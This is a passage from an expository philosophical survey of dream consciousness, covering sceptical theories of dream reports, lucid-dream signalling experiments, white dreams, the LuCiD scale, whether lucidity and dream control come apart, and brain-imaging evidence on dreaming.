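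Stoneham objects to any explanation of a sleeper's movements in terms of experiences and intentions. He imagines people who sometimes enter a "super-waking" state in which they can control their digestion at will. If similar changes happened in the intestines of someone merely awake, it would be a mistake to attribute them to hidden intentions. He thinks we make the same mistake when we explain a sleeper's movements by what would explain them in someone awake. The comparison works well for a sleeping dog's twitching legs. It works less well for the man in the attic, because he later described a fight, and nobody describes their digestion afterwards as something they were trying to do.

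The most precise evidence comes from lucid dreamers, who can use eye signals to mark when they start and finish a task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2014 study by Daniel Erlacher and colleagues in which some dream actions took slightly longer than they do when people are awake. This is hard to explain if the whole dream enters memory in an instant at waking. In another experiment, described by Rosen, an expert lucid dreamer called Worsley drew large numerals on the ground in his dream and followed his arm with his eyes. He flicked his eyes once after drawing a 1 and twice after drawing a 2, while electrodes on his forearm recorded his muscles tensing as he drew.

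Stoneham suggests that someone who goes to sleep intending to signal may do so automatically, then invent a lucid dream to explain the memory of having signalled. Rosen replies that automatic signals could occur in any period of sleep, whereas the recorded ones are accompanied by reports of lucid dreams. Worsley's experiment is an even bigger problem for Stoneham's suggestion, because Worsley's eye flicks had to match what his arm was doing.

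Stoneham also has a more general reply. If the signallers are awake, he argues, they are having an odd kind of daydream, which is not evidence about dreams. If they are asleep, they have an unusual ability, but we don't have to explain it by conscious experience. He is right that we don't have to, but conscious experience is the obvious explanation, because the signals have a meaning that the dreamer and the experimenter agreed on in advance, they come at the right times, and the dreamer later confirms them. We would need a good reason to reject that explanation, and Stoneham's only positive reason is his preferred theory of perception.

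| Evidence | Who provides it | What it shows about non-lucid dreams |
|---|---|---|
| Eye movements that match the reported scene | Ordinary sleepers | Part of the story may exist before waking, but the matches are unreliable |
| Acted-out dreams | People with REM sleep behaviour disorder | The general theme of some reports matches what the sleeper was doing |
| Timed tasks | Trained lucid dreamers | Nothing directly, though people can evidently have experiences in REM sleep |

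Windt accepts that none of this would convince a determined sceptic, since Dennett designed his theory to fit any finding. She argues that we should still trust dream reports, at least those given immediately after waking in good conditions, because doing so gives us the best overall explanation. If we trust them, we can say that people remember dreams in the same way as everything else, whereas the cassette theory needs a special process that happens only at waking. Trusting the reports also explains why some people stop dreaming after brain damage even though their memory is normal. Windt also points out that people with amnesia report images at sleep onset much like other people's, but this point is weaker against Stoneham, because such patients sometimes confabulate.

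A 2013 experiment by Horikawa and colleagues, which Windt also discusses, helps to distinguish between the sceptical theories. Three people slept in a brain scanner, and the researchers collected about 200 reports from sleep onset. They then showed the same people photographs of the kinds of objects they had mentioned, and trained a computer program to recognise the activity each kind produced in the visual cortex. The program used activity recorded during further sleep to predict which objects people would report, with about 60% accuracy. This accuracy is modest, but if people made up the objects after waking, their earlier brain activity shouldn't predict them at all. The result therefore counts against Stoneham, but not against Dennett, who can say that the brain was composing a story that nobody was experiencing.

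### If only lucid dreams were conscious

A sceptic could also take the option Weisberg mentioned, that lucid dreamers have experiences but ordinary dreamers don't. This would defeat the argument from dreams completely. Neither kind of dream would be an example of experience without reflection, because ordinary dreams wouldn't involve experience and lucid dreamers reflect.

Blackmore comes close to this position in *Response to questions on Allan Hobson's paper in Dream Consciousness*. She says it is "clearly untrue" that the self is in a conscious state during ordinary dreams, and contrasts them with lucid dreams, which people often describe as becoming more conscious. She also thinks we can't divide brain processes into conscious and unconscious ones, so she isn't simply dividing dreams that way.

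A defender of Rosenthal's theory might have a more definite reason for drawing the line at lucidity. Lucid dreamers can report their experiences during the dream, and Rosenthal thinks that people can report their mental states only if those states are conscious. Sebastián calls the resulting view "something of a reach", because it divides dreams into two fundamentally different kinds, one with experience and one without. Windt also thinks it looks contrived once the sceptic has accepted that lucid dreams and acted-out dreams are experiences. But she notes that lucid dreams may occur in a mixture of REM sleep and wakefulness, so we can't assume that ordinary dreams resemble them.

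We have better evidence about lucid dreamers because they can signal. Ordinary dreamers can't, however vivid their dreams are, so the absence of signals from them doesn't show that only lucid dreamers have experiences.

The view also has a strange consequence for dreams that become lucid partway through. Suppose the woman realises on the stairs that she is dreaming and, still asleep, remembers the tiger coming in from the garden. On this view, when she became lucid, her brain must have supplied a false memory of seeing it. This is the cassette theory with the memory inserted during sleep rather than on waking. Nothing rules this out, but there is no independent evidence for it.

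### What people add as they wake

Even if ordinary dreams are experiences, people may not describe them accurately. Rosen thinks that people often fabricate part of the story without meaning to, because dreams are bizarre and fade quickly. In her example, someone woken from REM sleep reported being chased but feeling no fear. When describing the same dream in the morning, they said they had been afraid. The psychologist David Foulkes thought that people infer such feelings from what happened to them in the dream.

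In a classic experiment on waking memory, Frederic Bartlett had people read a story called "The War of the Ghosts" and later retell it. Many left out the ghosts or replaced strange events with familiar ones. Bartlett's readers sometimes retold the story months later, but Rosen thinks dreams may change in the same way within moments, because people forget them much faster. Repeating a dream report doesn't solve the problem. In Horton's study of 56 people, those who rehearsed their dream reports kept telling them in the same way, while the others mentioned different parts at different times. The people who rehearsed seem to have remembered their report instead of the dream.

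Rosen expects lucid dreamers to give more accurate reports because they remember and reason better during the dream. If she is right, reports are least reliable for dreams in which people don't reflect, which are the dreams the argument depends on. She infers this partly because eye movements match lucid dreamers' reports better. But lucid dreamers also plan their eye movements in advance, which could explain the better match.

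### The same report from two different dreams

Errors of this kind cast more doubt on the claim that dreamers don't reflect than on the claim that they have experiences. The woman could be wrong about the tiger's colour, the order of events and how frightened she was, and still be right that she was experiencing something. But if she has forgotten even one moment of reflection, she is wrong that she never reflected.

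Suppose she wakes up and says, "A tiger came into my grandmother's kitchen and I ran upstairs." A researcher then asks whether she thought about her own thoughts or feelings during the dream. Her words could come from either of two dreams:

| | She never reflected | She reflected once |
|---|---|---|
| During the dream | She sees the tiger, feels afraid and runs. | She sees the tiger, feels afraid and runs. On the stairs she thinks, "I'm panicking, I can't think straight." |
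| What she says unprompted | "A tiger came in and I ran upstairs." | "A tiger came in and I ran upstairs." |
| If she answers "no" to the question | She is right. | She has forgotten the thought. |
| If she answers "yes" to the question | She assumes that anyone so frightened must have noticed it. | The question has reminded her of the thought. |

Neither her report nor her answer shows which dream she had, but they can make one more likely. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that people reflect in 100 out of 200 dreams, and that 60 of their reports of those dreams leave the reflection out. Of their reports of the other 100 dreams, 95 mention no reflection and 5 wrongly mention some. That makes 155 reports without reflection, of which 95, or 61%, come from dreams without any. The chance was 50% before the report, so the lack of reflection in the woman's report is only weak evidence that she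 didn't reflect in her dream.

Asking people directly whether they reflected during a dream can improve on this. Suppose that 100 people reflected and 100 didn't. When asked, 30 of those who reflected wrongly say "no", and 20 of those who didn't wrongly say "yes". Of the 110 people who say "no", 80 are right, or 73%. But if the question led many more people to invent reflection, the "yes" answers would become much less reliable. We would need to know both error rates to interpret the answers, but nobody can measure them by checking the dream.

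Dreamers may forget by the time they wake that they reflected, which makes it seriously difficult to tell from reports how often they reflect, or whether they can. This is less of a problem for the claim that people can have experiences without meta-awareness, since a few unreflective moments in a dream are enough to support it. To deny that such moments occur, a critic would have to say that dreamers reflect almost continuously and forget nearly all of it, when even awake people don't reflect that much.

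It is also easier to show that someone didn't realise she was dreaming than that she didn't reflect at all. If the woman remembers hiding from the tiger, planning to warn her sister and feeling relieved on waking, all of this suggests that she thought the tiger was real. It doesn't show that she never reflected, because she could have noticed how scared she was while she hid.

### White dreams

White dreams, which people are sure they had but can't describe at all, are an extreme case of this problem. In *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!*, Stucky (2025) reviewed 69 studies from 2000 to 2024 in which researchers woke healthy sleepers and asked about their experiences. In the studies that recorded white dreams, people reported them after an average of 24% of awakenings from non-REM sleep and 7% from REM sleep. They are also common outside the laboratory. *Nondual Awareness and Minimal Phenomenal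 Experience* mentions a study of carefully kept dream diaries in which about 30% of the dreams had no content.

The simplest explanation is that these people had an ordinary dream and forgot what was in it. *The individual determinants of morning dream recall* supports this, as it found that both white dreams and dreams people could describe followed sleep with long periods of light sleep. People who were more vulnerable to interference forgot the content of their dreams more often, while visual and verbal memory seemed to make no difference. Someone who is good at memorising pictures and words might still forget the tiger in her dream while she turns off her alarm and remembers a meeting.

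Another explanation is that there was little or nothing to forget. *Dreaming Characteristics in Non-Rapid Eye Movement Parasomnia* describes the suggestion that white dreams are fainter experiences, with brain activity between the levels found when people recall a dream and when they report none. Some might be a minimal form of consciousness, with no images or story. If so, they might be good examples of experience without reflection, but people who can't remember what happened in a dream also can't report whether they thought about their own minds during it.

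White dreams suggest that people can remember having had an experience after forgetting everything it contained. This is another reason to treat reports as better evidence that experience was present than that reflection was absent. A sceptic such as Stoneham could deny that people are remembering an experience at all, and say that a white dream is the confused feeling they have on waking, before they have made up a story to explain it.

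### How researchers wake people and what they ask

Some sleep that seems dreamless probably contained dreams that the sleeper forgot. Stucky found that people recalled experiences about 10 percentage points more often when researchers woke them by calling their name than when they used an alarm or another sound. The difference was about 20 points in non-REM sleep. Recall was also about 14 points higher at home than in the laboratory, and about 9 points lower in studies that lasted several days. These figures compare different studies, only a few of which took place at home, so other differences between the studies may have contributed. But the way someone is woken can't change whether they were dreaming beforehand, so if it changes how often people report dreams, some of those who report nothing must have forgotten.

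None of these comparisons measured reflection. Still, if an alarm can make someone forget a whole dream, it can presumably make them forget a single thought from one. In a database of individual awakenings, Stucky also found that recall from non-REM sleep varied more between people than chance, age, sex and differences between the studies could explain. He didn't find this for REM sleep, but he had REM data on fewer people.

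In Stucky's analysis, people were about as likely to recall something whether researchers asked what they had dreamed or what had been going through their mind. But the method can greatly affect which details people report. Windt cites a study by Merritt and colleagues in which people reported emotions ten times as often when they went through their dream line by line as when they described it freely. Some of the additional emotions were probably in the dream, but people hadn't thought to mention them. Others may have been added later, like the fear in the chase dream. Questions about reflection, such as those in the MACE, could likewise lead people to mention reflection they would have left out, or to add reflection that wasn't in the dream.

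The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a shift in how philosophers approach these difficulties. According to Demšar and Windt (2024), they used to debate a single problem, whether dream reports are evidence of experience at all. Now they face several, such as when to use free reports, questionnaires or detailed interviews, and whether dreamers or outside judges should rate the results. Free reports are likely to miss some of the reflection in dreams, and questionnaires may prompt people to report reflection that didn't occur. An interviewer can ask exactly what the person thought and when, but has more chances to suggest an answer.

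Windt reports that fewer people described their dreams as black and white when they could answer that they had forgotten the colours. People who can't remember whether they reflected in a dream may likewise say that they didn't. Neither the MACE nor the scale that Başer and colleagues developed has a separate answer for "I don't remember". Researchers could easily add one, which would keep some forgotten reflection from being counted as absent.

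Training dreamers to observe themselves more carefully would be riskier. Windt notes that people can learn to report their dreams better, but that training them to observe their experience *during* a dream may change the dream. If the woman practised noticing her thoughts every day until she began to do it in her sleep, her reports might become more accurate, but they would no longer describe the unreflective dreams the researchers wanted to study.

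## Whether knowing that one is dreaming and controlling the dream come apart

In ordinary dreams, people usually neither know that they are dreaming nor control what happens. If control required knowing that one is dreaming (lucidity), the lack of lucidity would be enough to explain the lack of control. To show that the two are fully independent, researchers would have to find both lucid dreams without control and controlled dreams without lucidity. They have good evidence of the first but much weaker evidence of the second.

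### The LuCiD scale

In *Measuring consciousness in dreams*, Voss, Schermelleh-Engel and colleagues (2013) developed the Lucidity and Consciousness in Dreams scale (LuCiD) to measure how lucid dreams differ from ordinary ones. People rate 28 statements about a recent dream from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Voss and colleagues began with 50 statements and collected ratings of 158 dreams, 50 of them lucid. They used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of statements that people tend to rate alike, and kept the 24 statements that grouped most clearly. After adding four statements about emotion, they tested the grouping on 151 more dreams, 117 of them reported after awakenings from REM sleep in a laboratory.

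The 28 statements form eight groups, or factors. "Dissociation" here means the feeling of watching oneself from outside, not the separation of two capacities.

| Factor | Sample statement (shortened) | Ordinary dreams | Lucid dreams | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insight | I was aware that what I experienced wasn't real | 0.4 | 3.3 | 2.93 |
| Control | I could influence the story at will | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.60 |
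| Thought | I often thought about my own actions | 2.1 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Memory | I felt I could remember my waking life | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0.80 |
| Positive emotion | I had strong positive feelings | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.68 |
| Dissociation | I saw myself from outside | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.59 |
| Negative emotion | I felt very anxious | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Realism | Most events could have happened in waking life | 3.1 | 2.8 | −0.31 (not significant) |

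Voss and colleagues give the averages for each kind of dream only in a graph. The averages above are estimates from their other figures, and assume that 29 of the 151 dreams were lucid, as one of their statistical tests implies. (Some rows in the paper's summary tables seem to have the wrong labels, so the estimates start from the averages for individual statements. The paper also has a minus sign before the difference for thought, which must be a misprint, since the text says that lucid dreams scored higher.)

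Realism and negative emotion were the only factors that did not differ significantly between lucid and non-lucid dreams. Voss and colleagues conclude that people can realise they are dreaming without the dream becoming any less realistic. This fits the idea that the woman could see the same tiger before and after becoming lucid, but the evidence is modest. The study included so few lucid dreams that realism could in fact be almost a full point lower in them. The realism statements also cover whether the events, thoughts and emotions would have been the same in waking life, so they don't measure how vivid a dream looks.

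In 2021, the dream researcher Remington Mallett and colleagues pointed out that control and dissociation stay below the scale's midpoint of 2.5 even in lucid dreams, so it is unclear whether they are characteristic of lucid dreams at all. The published figures support them on control. The average for all 151 dreams was 0.55, so ordinary dreams must have averaged less than that. Lucid dreams scored 1.60 higher, so they can't have averaged more than 2.15. (Elsewhere the paper gives averages of 4.98 for men and 4.01 for women, which are impossible if the other figures are right.)

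The low average of 1.8 could come from every lucid dreamer having a little control, or from about a third having almost complete control and the rest almost none. People reported more control in lucid dreams at home than in the laboratory, where some said it was harder to immerse themselves in the dream.

The wording of the statements may also keep the scores low. Four of the five control statements describe feats that are impossible in waking life, such as walking through walls or changing objects by magic. A lucid dreamer who decided to open the garden door and let the tiger out would get no credit on those four statements. An ordinary dreamer who found herself flying, however, might agree that she had performed a supernatural action, even if she had not decided to fly.

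### What separate factors do and do not show

In the 151 dreams, insight and control were separate factors, but they correlated at .78. People who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too. This doesn't tell us whether either can occur without the other, as two invented sets of 100 dreams show:

| | Lucid with control | Lucid only | Control only | Neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
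| Set A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60 | .61 |
| Set B | 23 | 9 | 8 | 60 | .61 |

The correlation between lucidity and control is the same in sets A and B, even though set A contains no dreams with control but without lucidity and set B contains eight. Researchers therefore have to count individual dreams of each kind to find out whether control ever occurs without lucidity. Voss and colleagues believe that people normally control dreams only when they know they are dreaming, and finding two factors is compatible with that.

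The thought and memory factors correlated at .87, which made Voss and colleagues doubt that the two were really distinct. Ratings of the three dissociation statements don't correlate well with one another. In *Virtual reality as a metacognitive training tool for lucid dreaming*, a later study that used the LuCiD scale, insight and control were again higher on nights with lucid dreams, but dissociation was not. Participants in that study gave each statement the highest rating that fitted any dream they remembered from the night. A participant could therefore score highly on both insight and control by being lucid in one dream and turning a tiger into a cat in another.

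### Lucidity without control

Lucid dreamers often fail to do what they had planned. In *The Phenomenology of Lucid Dreaming*, Stumbrys, Erlacher and colleagues (2014) surveyed 571 people who had had lucid dreams, using an online questionnaire on a German website about the subject. About 59% had tried to do something in a lucid dream that they had planned while awake, most often flying. On average, respondents estimated that they remembered 48.5% of their plans during the dream and carried out 44.1% of those they remembered, an overall success rate of about 21%.

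Many of these failures don't show lucidity without control, because a dreamer who forgets her plan doesn't try to carry it out, and one who wakes up no longer has a dream to control. When Stumbrys and colleagues asked why attempts had failed, 192 answers were about waking up, 42 about a lack of clarity and 30 about self-doubt. Another 156 described difficulties in carrying out the plan, and in 107 of these the dream characters wouldn't allow it. These 156 answers are the best evidence in the survey, because in most of them people knew they were dreaming, tried to do something and couldn't. The exact numbers are less reliable, since the questionnaire gave early waking and resistance from the dream as examples, and these were also the most common answers.

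Children and adolescents also seem to have limited control. Aviram and Soffer-Dudek (2018), in *Lucid Dreaming: Intensity, But Not Frequency, Is Inversely Related to Psychopathology*, cite a 2012 study by Voss and colleagues in which only 37% of the young people could regularly influence what happened once they knew they were dreaming. The others may have done so occasionally, or may not have wanted to. Lucid dreamers in the survey by Stumbrys and colleagues said they let the dream continue about 44% of the time, as if they hadn't noticed they were dreaming. People who choose not to interfere with a dream may still be able to control it.

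Lucid nightmares are more convincing evidence that people can know they are dreaming without controlling the dream, because people in them badly want control. Schredl and Bulkeley (2020), in *Lucid nightmares*, define them as frightening dreams in which the dreamer knows she is dreaming but can't change the plot, can't wake up deliberately, or both. For example, a dreamer who knows she is dreaming might order a tiger to vanish and see it keep coming.

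Researchers have also set lucid dreamers a task and asked them immediately after waking how it went. Peters, Bonamino and colleagues (2025), in *Juggling the Limits of Lucidity*, asked four people to juggle three balls in a lucid dream. All four had at least one lucid dream in the laboratory, but only two tried to juggle:

- One man became lucid when he noticed unusually large crowds. He couldn't find any balls at first, and when he did, he just held them. Later in the night he dreamed that the researcher brought him oranges, and he juggled those, eventually moving them with his mind. When he noticed that this broke the laws of physics, they fell.
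- Another man had no balls. He made the movements anyway in the hope that some would appear, but none did. The researcher, as a character in his dream, then covered his eyes.
- A third man forgot the task and waited for someone to tell him what to do. He floated and spun in the air without meaning to.
- A woman remembered that she was supposed to juggle, but something interrupted her before she could try.

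The second man is the clearest example of lucidity with only partial control. He rated control of his body and movements at the maximum of 5, but he couldn't get the balls he wanted. By the definitions used here, he had full control of his dream self's ordinary actions but little or no dream control. The first man shows that control can change within one night. He lost control of the oranges when he reflected on how impossible they were, so thinking about the dream may interfere with control.

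Four participants are too few to show how common any of this is. Peters and colleagues also divided them into high-control and low-control pairs by the participants' own ratings, so the pairs would be expected to differ in control. The recordings confirmed that the participants were asleep, but the evidence that they were lucid comes from their reports after waking. Still, together with the survey and the nightmares, these dreams make it hard to argue that knowing one is dreaming is enough to control the dream.

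### Control without lucidity

People sometimes cite a French survey as evidence that dreamers can also control a dream without knowing that they are dreaming. In *Investigating on the Methodology Effect When Evaluating Lucid Dream*, Ribeiro, Gounden and Quaglino (2016) asked 154 students to rate how often they had been aware that they were dreaming and, separately, how often they had been able to control a dream's content, each on a six-point scale from "never" to "many times a week".

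Of the 113 students who had been aware that they were dreaming at least once, 79 (70%) reported control less often than awareness. Of the 76 who had controlled a dream at least once, 23 (30%) "also reported a low frequency of dream awareness". A low frequency isn't zero, so this doesn't show that the 23 students had controlled dreams without ever being lucid. It is unclear whether Ribeiro and colleagues mean that these students were seldom aware of dreaming or that they were aware of it less often than they had control.

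Suppose a student has had two lucid dreams in her life and has controlled only those two, so she has never controlled a dream without being lucid. If she had instead controlled ten dreams, at least eight of them can't have been lucid. The survey would support control without lucidity if the 23 students were like her in the second case, but the paper's wording doesn't make clear whether they were.

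Even then, it would be an inference from rough totals, not evidence about a particular dream. Students had to remember how often something had happened over many years and choose a broad category. Four lucid dreams and four controlled dreams could be the same four dreams or eight different ones, so equal totals wouldn't establish whether lucidity and control occurred together. If both occurred in one dream, the totals wouldn't show which came first. The woman might turn the tiger into a cat, find this odd and only then realise that she is dreaming. She would count the dream under both headings, although she had control before she was lucid. To find such cases, researchers would have to ask about lucidity and control at the same moment in the same dream.

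The students may also have understood "control" differently, and some may have counted their dream self's ordinary actions, such as running upstairs.

Some non-lucid dreamers carry out tasks they agreed to while awake. In *Smooth tracking of visual targets distinguishes lucid REM sleep dreaming*, LaBerge and colleagues describe a participant who was supposed to follow a moving target with his eyes in a lucid dream. Instead, he dreamed that he was practising the task in the laboratory, and didn't realise he had been dreaming until he woke up. The recording showed that his eyes had followed the target smoothly, much as other participants' eyes did in lucid dreams. So he performed a controlled action without being lucid, and the evidence for this goes beyond his own report. But this wasn't dream control, because he didn't change the scene or the story.

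Researchers disagree about which ability is more demanding. On the scale of self-reflectiveness that Moffitt and colleagues used, control over the story ranks just below lucidity, which suggests that dreamers could gain control first. Voss and colleagues think control depends on insight. The evidence on lucid dreams is better because a lucid dreamer can report that she tried to control the dream and failed. Someone who controls a dream without being lucid has no reason to find her control unusual, especially if the dream explains it, for example as a spell she learned at school.

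### Which parts of the will return with lucidity

Control of the dream is only one aspect of agency. Dresler and colleagues studied others by giving an adapted questionnaire about the will to ten experienced lucid dreamers. They had verified in the laboratory that five of the ten could dream lucidly. Each person filled in the questionnaire at least once after an ordinary dream, at least once after a lucid dream and at least once at the end of a normal day. Scores run from 1 (not at all) to 4 (wholly).

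| | Awake | Lucid dreams | Ordinary dreams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling free to act as one wants | 3.10 | 3.33 | 2.21 |
| Planning | 2.81 | 1.40 | 1.29 |
| Acting promptly on intentions | 2.43 | 3.43 | 2.49 |
| Concentration | 2.65 | 2.67 | 2.76 |
| Access to one's feelings and intentions under stress | 3.35 | 3.23 | 3.03 |
| Consistency of behaviour and emotion | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.06 |

The last three rows show no significant differences. In the others, lucidity greatly affects how free people feel and how readily they act on their intentions, but barely affects how much they plan. Someone may therefore know she is dreaming and feel entirely free without ever working out what she wants to do. Dresler and colleagues suggest that lucid dreamers have little need to plan because they know the obstacles in their way aren't real.

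Dresler and colleagues measured how promptly and decisively people felt they acted. Dreamers can act promptly even when something in the dream prevents them from doing what they planned, as the man who mimed juggling without any balls did. These scores therefore may not conflict with the survey by Stumbrys and colleagues, in which people carried out fewer than half of the plans they remembered.

The study is very small, and its participants rated how such dreams usually feel, using the latest one only as a reminder. Their ratings may therefore partly reflect their general beliefs about lucid dreams. Even so, the scores are evidence against the idea that a single ability called "control" is missing from ordinary dreams and returns with lucidity.

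### How much a lucid dreamer has to know

Whether lucidity and control can occur separately also depends on what counts as lucidity. Peters and colleagues treat both as matters of degree and cite a 2021 study by Mallett and colleagues, in which thirteen students spent a week trying to have lucid dreams. Each morning the students rated how aware they had been that they were dreaming, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very much), and explained their rating.

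The students used the whole scale, but their explanations suggest that it measured more than one thing. Some who chose 1 had only noticed that something was odd, and one said she'd had no idea she was asleep. Many of those who chose 3 had realised they were dreaming, but chose 3 rather than 4 because they realised it late, kept losing the thought or had only partial control. So there may still be a fairly clear line between knowing and not knowing, with differences in clarity, duration and control on either side of it.

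Students who reported more awareness also reported more control, but some may have lowered their awareness rating because they lacked control. If so, part of the link between lucidity and control comes from how they used the scale.

The philosopher Lana Kühle questioned whether the insight in a lucid dream is knowledge. She thought self-knowledge was too demanding a concept and suggested self-awareness instead, meaning an awareness of being in a certain experience. Voss replied in *Reflections on Insight* that insight is a passing thought rather than a lasting state, and that it doesn't usually occur in dreams. Having the thought once may be enough for someone to call the dream lucid afterwards.

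Suppose the woman thinks "this is a dream" on the stairs, then turns the tiger into a cat in the bedroom without having that thought again. If lucidity is a passing thought, she wasn't lucid when she changed the tiger. If it is a kind of self-awareness, whether she was lucid depends on whether she still experienced the scene as a dream. If it is knowledge, which is how this reference uses the word, she may have been lucid all along, just as people know their own address while thinking about something else. On this last view, she controlled the dream without lucidity only if she had gone back to believing that the tiger was real. This can happen, since lucid dreamers sometimes start treating dream characters as real people.

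People also don't have to reason their way to lucidity. Windt and Voss (2018) argue in *Spontaneous thought, insight, and control in lucid dreams* that the insight can arise spontaneously. The LuCiD results give this some support, because insight correlated less strongly with thought (.47) than with control (.78). Voss and colleagues would have expected a much closer link with thought if people usually became lucid by reasoning. The juggling participant who forgot his task also said that becoming lucid always felt as if someone had knocked and told him he was dreaming.

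Something similar may be true of control. The man who couldn't juggle the balls succeeded after a dream researcher turned up with oranges. He wanted something to juggle, but he doesn't seem to have deliberately produced the researcher or the oranges. His wish may have influenced the dream without his directing it, or their appearance may have been a coincidence. Neither he nor anyone else can tell which from his report.

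### Mental autonomy and the will

Thomas Metzinger uses the term "mental autonomy" for the ability to direct one's own attention and thinking, which he thinks people usually lack in ordinary dreams. He and Windt linked lucidity to the return of this ability. But if insight can arise spontaneously, a dreamer doesn't need mental autonomy to become lucid, even if lucidity then helps her regain it. Lucid dreamers also don't always regain it fully. The participant who waited for someone to tell him what to do knew that he was dreaming but never turned his attention to the task he had come to the laboratory to perform.

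In the study by Dresler and colleagues, people reported concentrating as well in ordinary dreams as when awake. This seems to count against Metzinger, but the concentration questions are about how easily people get distracted. A woman running from a tiger is not easily distracted, even though the tiger holds her attention without her directing it. A better test would be whether she could decide to think about something else.

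Jonathan Ichikawa claims that dreams are subject to the will even without deliberate control. Breathing is a useful comparison. People normally breathe without thinking about it, but breathing is subject to the will because they can hold their breath if they choose. Likewise, if lucid dreamers can change what they see, the imagery in ordinary dreams might also be subject to the will, even though ordinary dreamers don't use this power.

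Failed attempts at control don't refute Ichikawa, because people can't always control what they imagine either. Someone can deliberately imagine one tune and still be unable to get another out of their head. A bigger difficulty is that lucidity may give dreamers the power to change the dream. People can hold their breath without first entering a different state, but lucid dreamers have regained knowledge they previously lacked, and their brain activity may differ as well. So when someone turns a tiger into a cat after becoming lucid, this doesn't show that she could have done so a minute earlier. Well-documented control in non-lucid dreams would support Ichikawa much better, but the evidence is weakest there. If he is right anyway, the woman running upstairs has experience without controlling the dream, though she could control it.

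## What brain recordings show about dreams with and without lucidity

We can't tell from dream reports whether an ordinary dreamer had access to what she saw, so Sebastián relied on brain scans. His argument works only if the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC) is too inactive in REM sleep to support access, and he expected it to become active again in lucid dreams. Good evidence shows that the dlPFC is less active in REM sleep than in waking, but this doesn't mean it has stopped working. The evidence that it becomes more active again in lucid dreams comes mostly from small early studies, and the largest EEG study so far found no clear sign of this.

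### The dlPFC in REM sleep

Most of the evidence on REM sleep comes from positron emission tomography (PET). Researchers inject water containing a radioactive form of oxygen, and a scanner detects where it collects in the brain. More of the water reaches areas with greater blood flow, which is an indirect sign that the neurons there are more active (Pereira, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Sleep neuroimaging*).

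In 1996, Pierre Maquet and colleagues scanned seven people who stayed in steady REM sleep and recalled dreams when woken. For *Regional cerebral blood flow throughout the sleep-wake cycle* (1997), Allen Braun and colleagues scanned 37 men before sleep, in deep sleep, in REM sleep and after waking. According to *Dreaming as a story-telling instinct*, which summarises these and similar studies, much of the brain becomes less active as people fall asleep. In REM sleep, emotional areas near the midline return to their waking level or exceed it, while the outer parts of the frontal cortex stay about as inactive as in non-REM sleep. *Virtual reality and consciousness inference in dreaming* identifies the dlPFC as the area that stays less active. In 2005, Maquet and colleagues pooled a large set of scans and found that the drop in activity during REM sleep was confined to the lower and middle frontal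 cortex and part of the parietal cortex. The middle frontal cortex includes much of the dlPFC, so this finding supports Sebastián's premise.

But the drop could be small. Suppose, in made-up units, that the woman's dlPFC has an activity level of 100 while she lies awake and 85 while she dreams of the tiger. A map of the difference would show the dlPFC as deactivated, although most of its activity remains. The map also wouldn't show how much activity access requires, which could be 90 or 20.

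A PET scan also adds up activity over seconds to minutes, so it could easily miss activity in the woman's dlPFC that lasted only for the moment in which she compared the stairs with the garden door. And researchers often didn't know what the sleeper was dreaming. Maquet's seven participants did recall dreams, but Horton (2023) points out that researchers did not sample dreams during the scans, so our picture of the dreaming brain combines scans of REM sleep with what dreams are like in general.

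Domhoff adds that the frontal areas he links to self-reflection, including the dlPFC, are relatively inactive in all stages of sleep, including periods of deep sleep from which people report nothing. Low dlPFC activity therefore doesn't distinguish sleepers who are dreaming from those who aren't.

### Dreaming and dreamless sleep within one stage

To find out what does distinguish them, researchers have to compare people in the same stage of sleep. Siclari, Baird and colleagues did this in *The neural correlates of dreaming* (2017), using EEG with 256 electrodes. They woke 32 people a total of 233 times in one experiment, and seven trained people a total of 815 times in another. They then compared the recordings from just before reports of a dream with those from just before reports of no experience.

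In a region at the back of the brain that Siclari and colleagues call the posterior "hot zone", slow activity (1 to 4 cycles per second, or Hz) was weaker before reports of dreams than before reports of no experience. The region covers the occipital lobe and extends up to the precuneus, on the inner surface of the parietal lobe. Slow activity occurs when neurons repeatedly fall silent together, so the region was in a more wake-like state before dream reports. The difference was much the same in REM sleep, but that comparison included only ten participants because people seldom report no experience after REM sleep.

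In a third experiment, the researchers tried to predict dreams as they happened. A computer monitored the hot zone in seven new participants during non-REM sleep and woke them when the activity there suggested either dreaming or no experience. The researchers discarded recordings with too much interference. In the rest, the computer predicted a dream 36 times and was right 33 times. It predicted no experience 26 times and was right 21 times, which made its overall accuracy 87%.

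Siclari and colleagues also studied white dreams, which people report having but can't describe. Slow activity in the hot zone was weaker before reports of white dreams than before reports of no experience, and it did not differ between white and remembered dreams. But remembered dreams came with more fast activity in frontal and parietal areas than white dreams did. This seems to fit Sebastián's view well, since activity at the back of the brain is associated with having an experience and activity further forward with being able to describe it. However, the frontal activity might reflect storing the dream in memory, or white dreams might have less content.

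Two other results fit his view less well. In REM sleep, dreams came with *more* fast activity in frontal and temporal areas than dreamless periods did. Frontal activity also depended on the kind of dream. When the trained participants rated their REM dreams on a scale from purely perceptual to purely thought-like, the more thought-like ones had more fast activity in frontal areas, and the more perceptual ones had more in areas further back. Rosen's pluralism predicts something like this, and it means that the average for REM sleep says little about any one dream. (The areas in these results are broad, and Siclari and colleagues don't single out the dlPFC.)

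The study also gives some support to the premise that people have visual experiences in REM sleep. When people dreamed of faces, they had more fast activity in a brain region that specialises in faces during waking, and when they dreamed of speech, they had more in a language area. The statistical evidence for these links is fairly weak, with one-tailed p values between .02 and .05.

Later attempts to detect dreaming from the EEG have been less successful. In *The Dream Catcher experiment* (Wong, Noreika and colleagues, 2020), analysts who didn't know which recordings came before dream reports found no marker of dreaming in the strength of the EEG rhythms. Wong and colleagues later used the pooled 2025 database of awakenings to train computer programs to tell experience from no experience. Given one recording of each kind, the best program for non-REM sleep would rank them correctly about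 59% of the time, and the best one for REM sleep about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. These programs used only three electrodes, one of them at the back of the head, so they weren't a fair test of the hot zone. Still, Stucky cites a recent review that found no consensus on which brain activity goes with dreaming.

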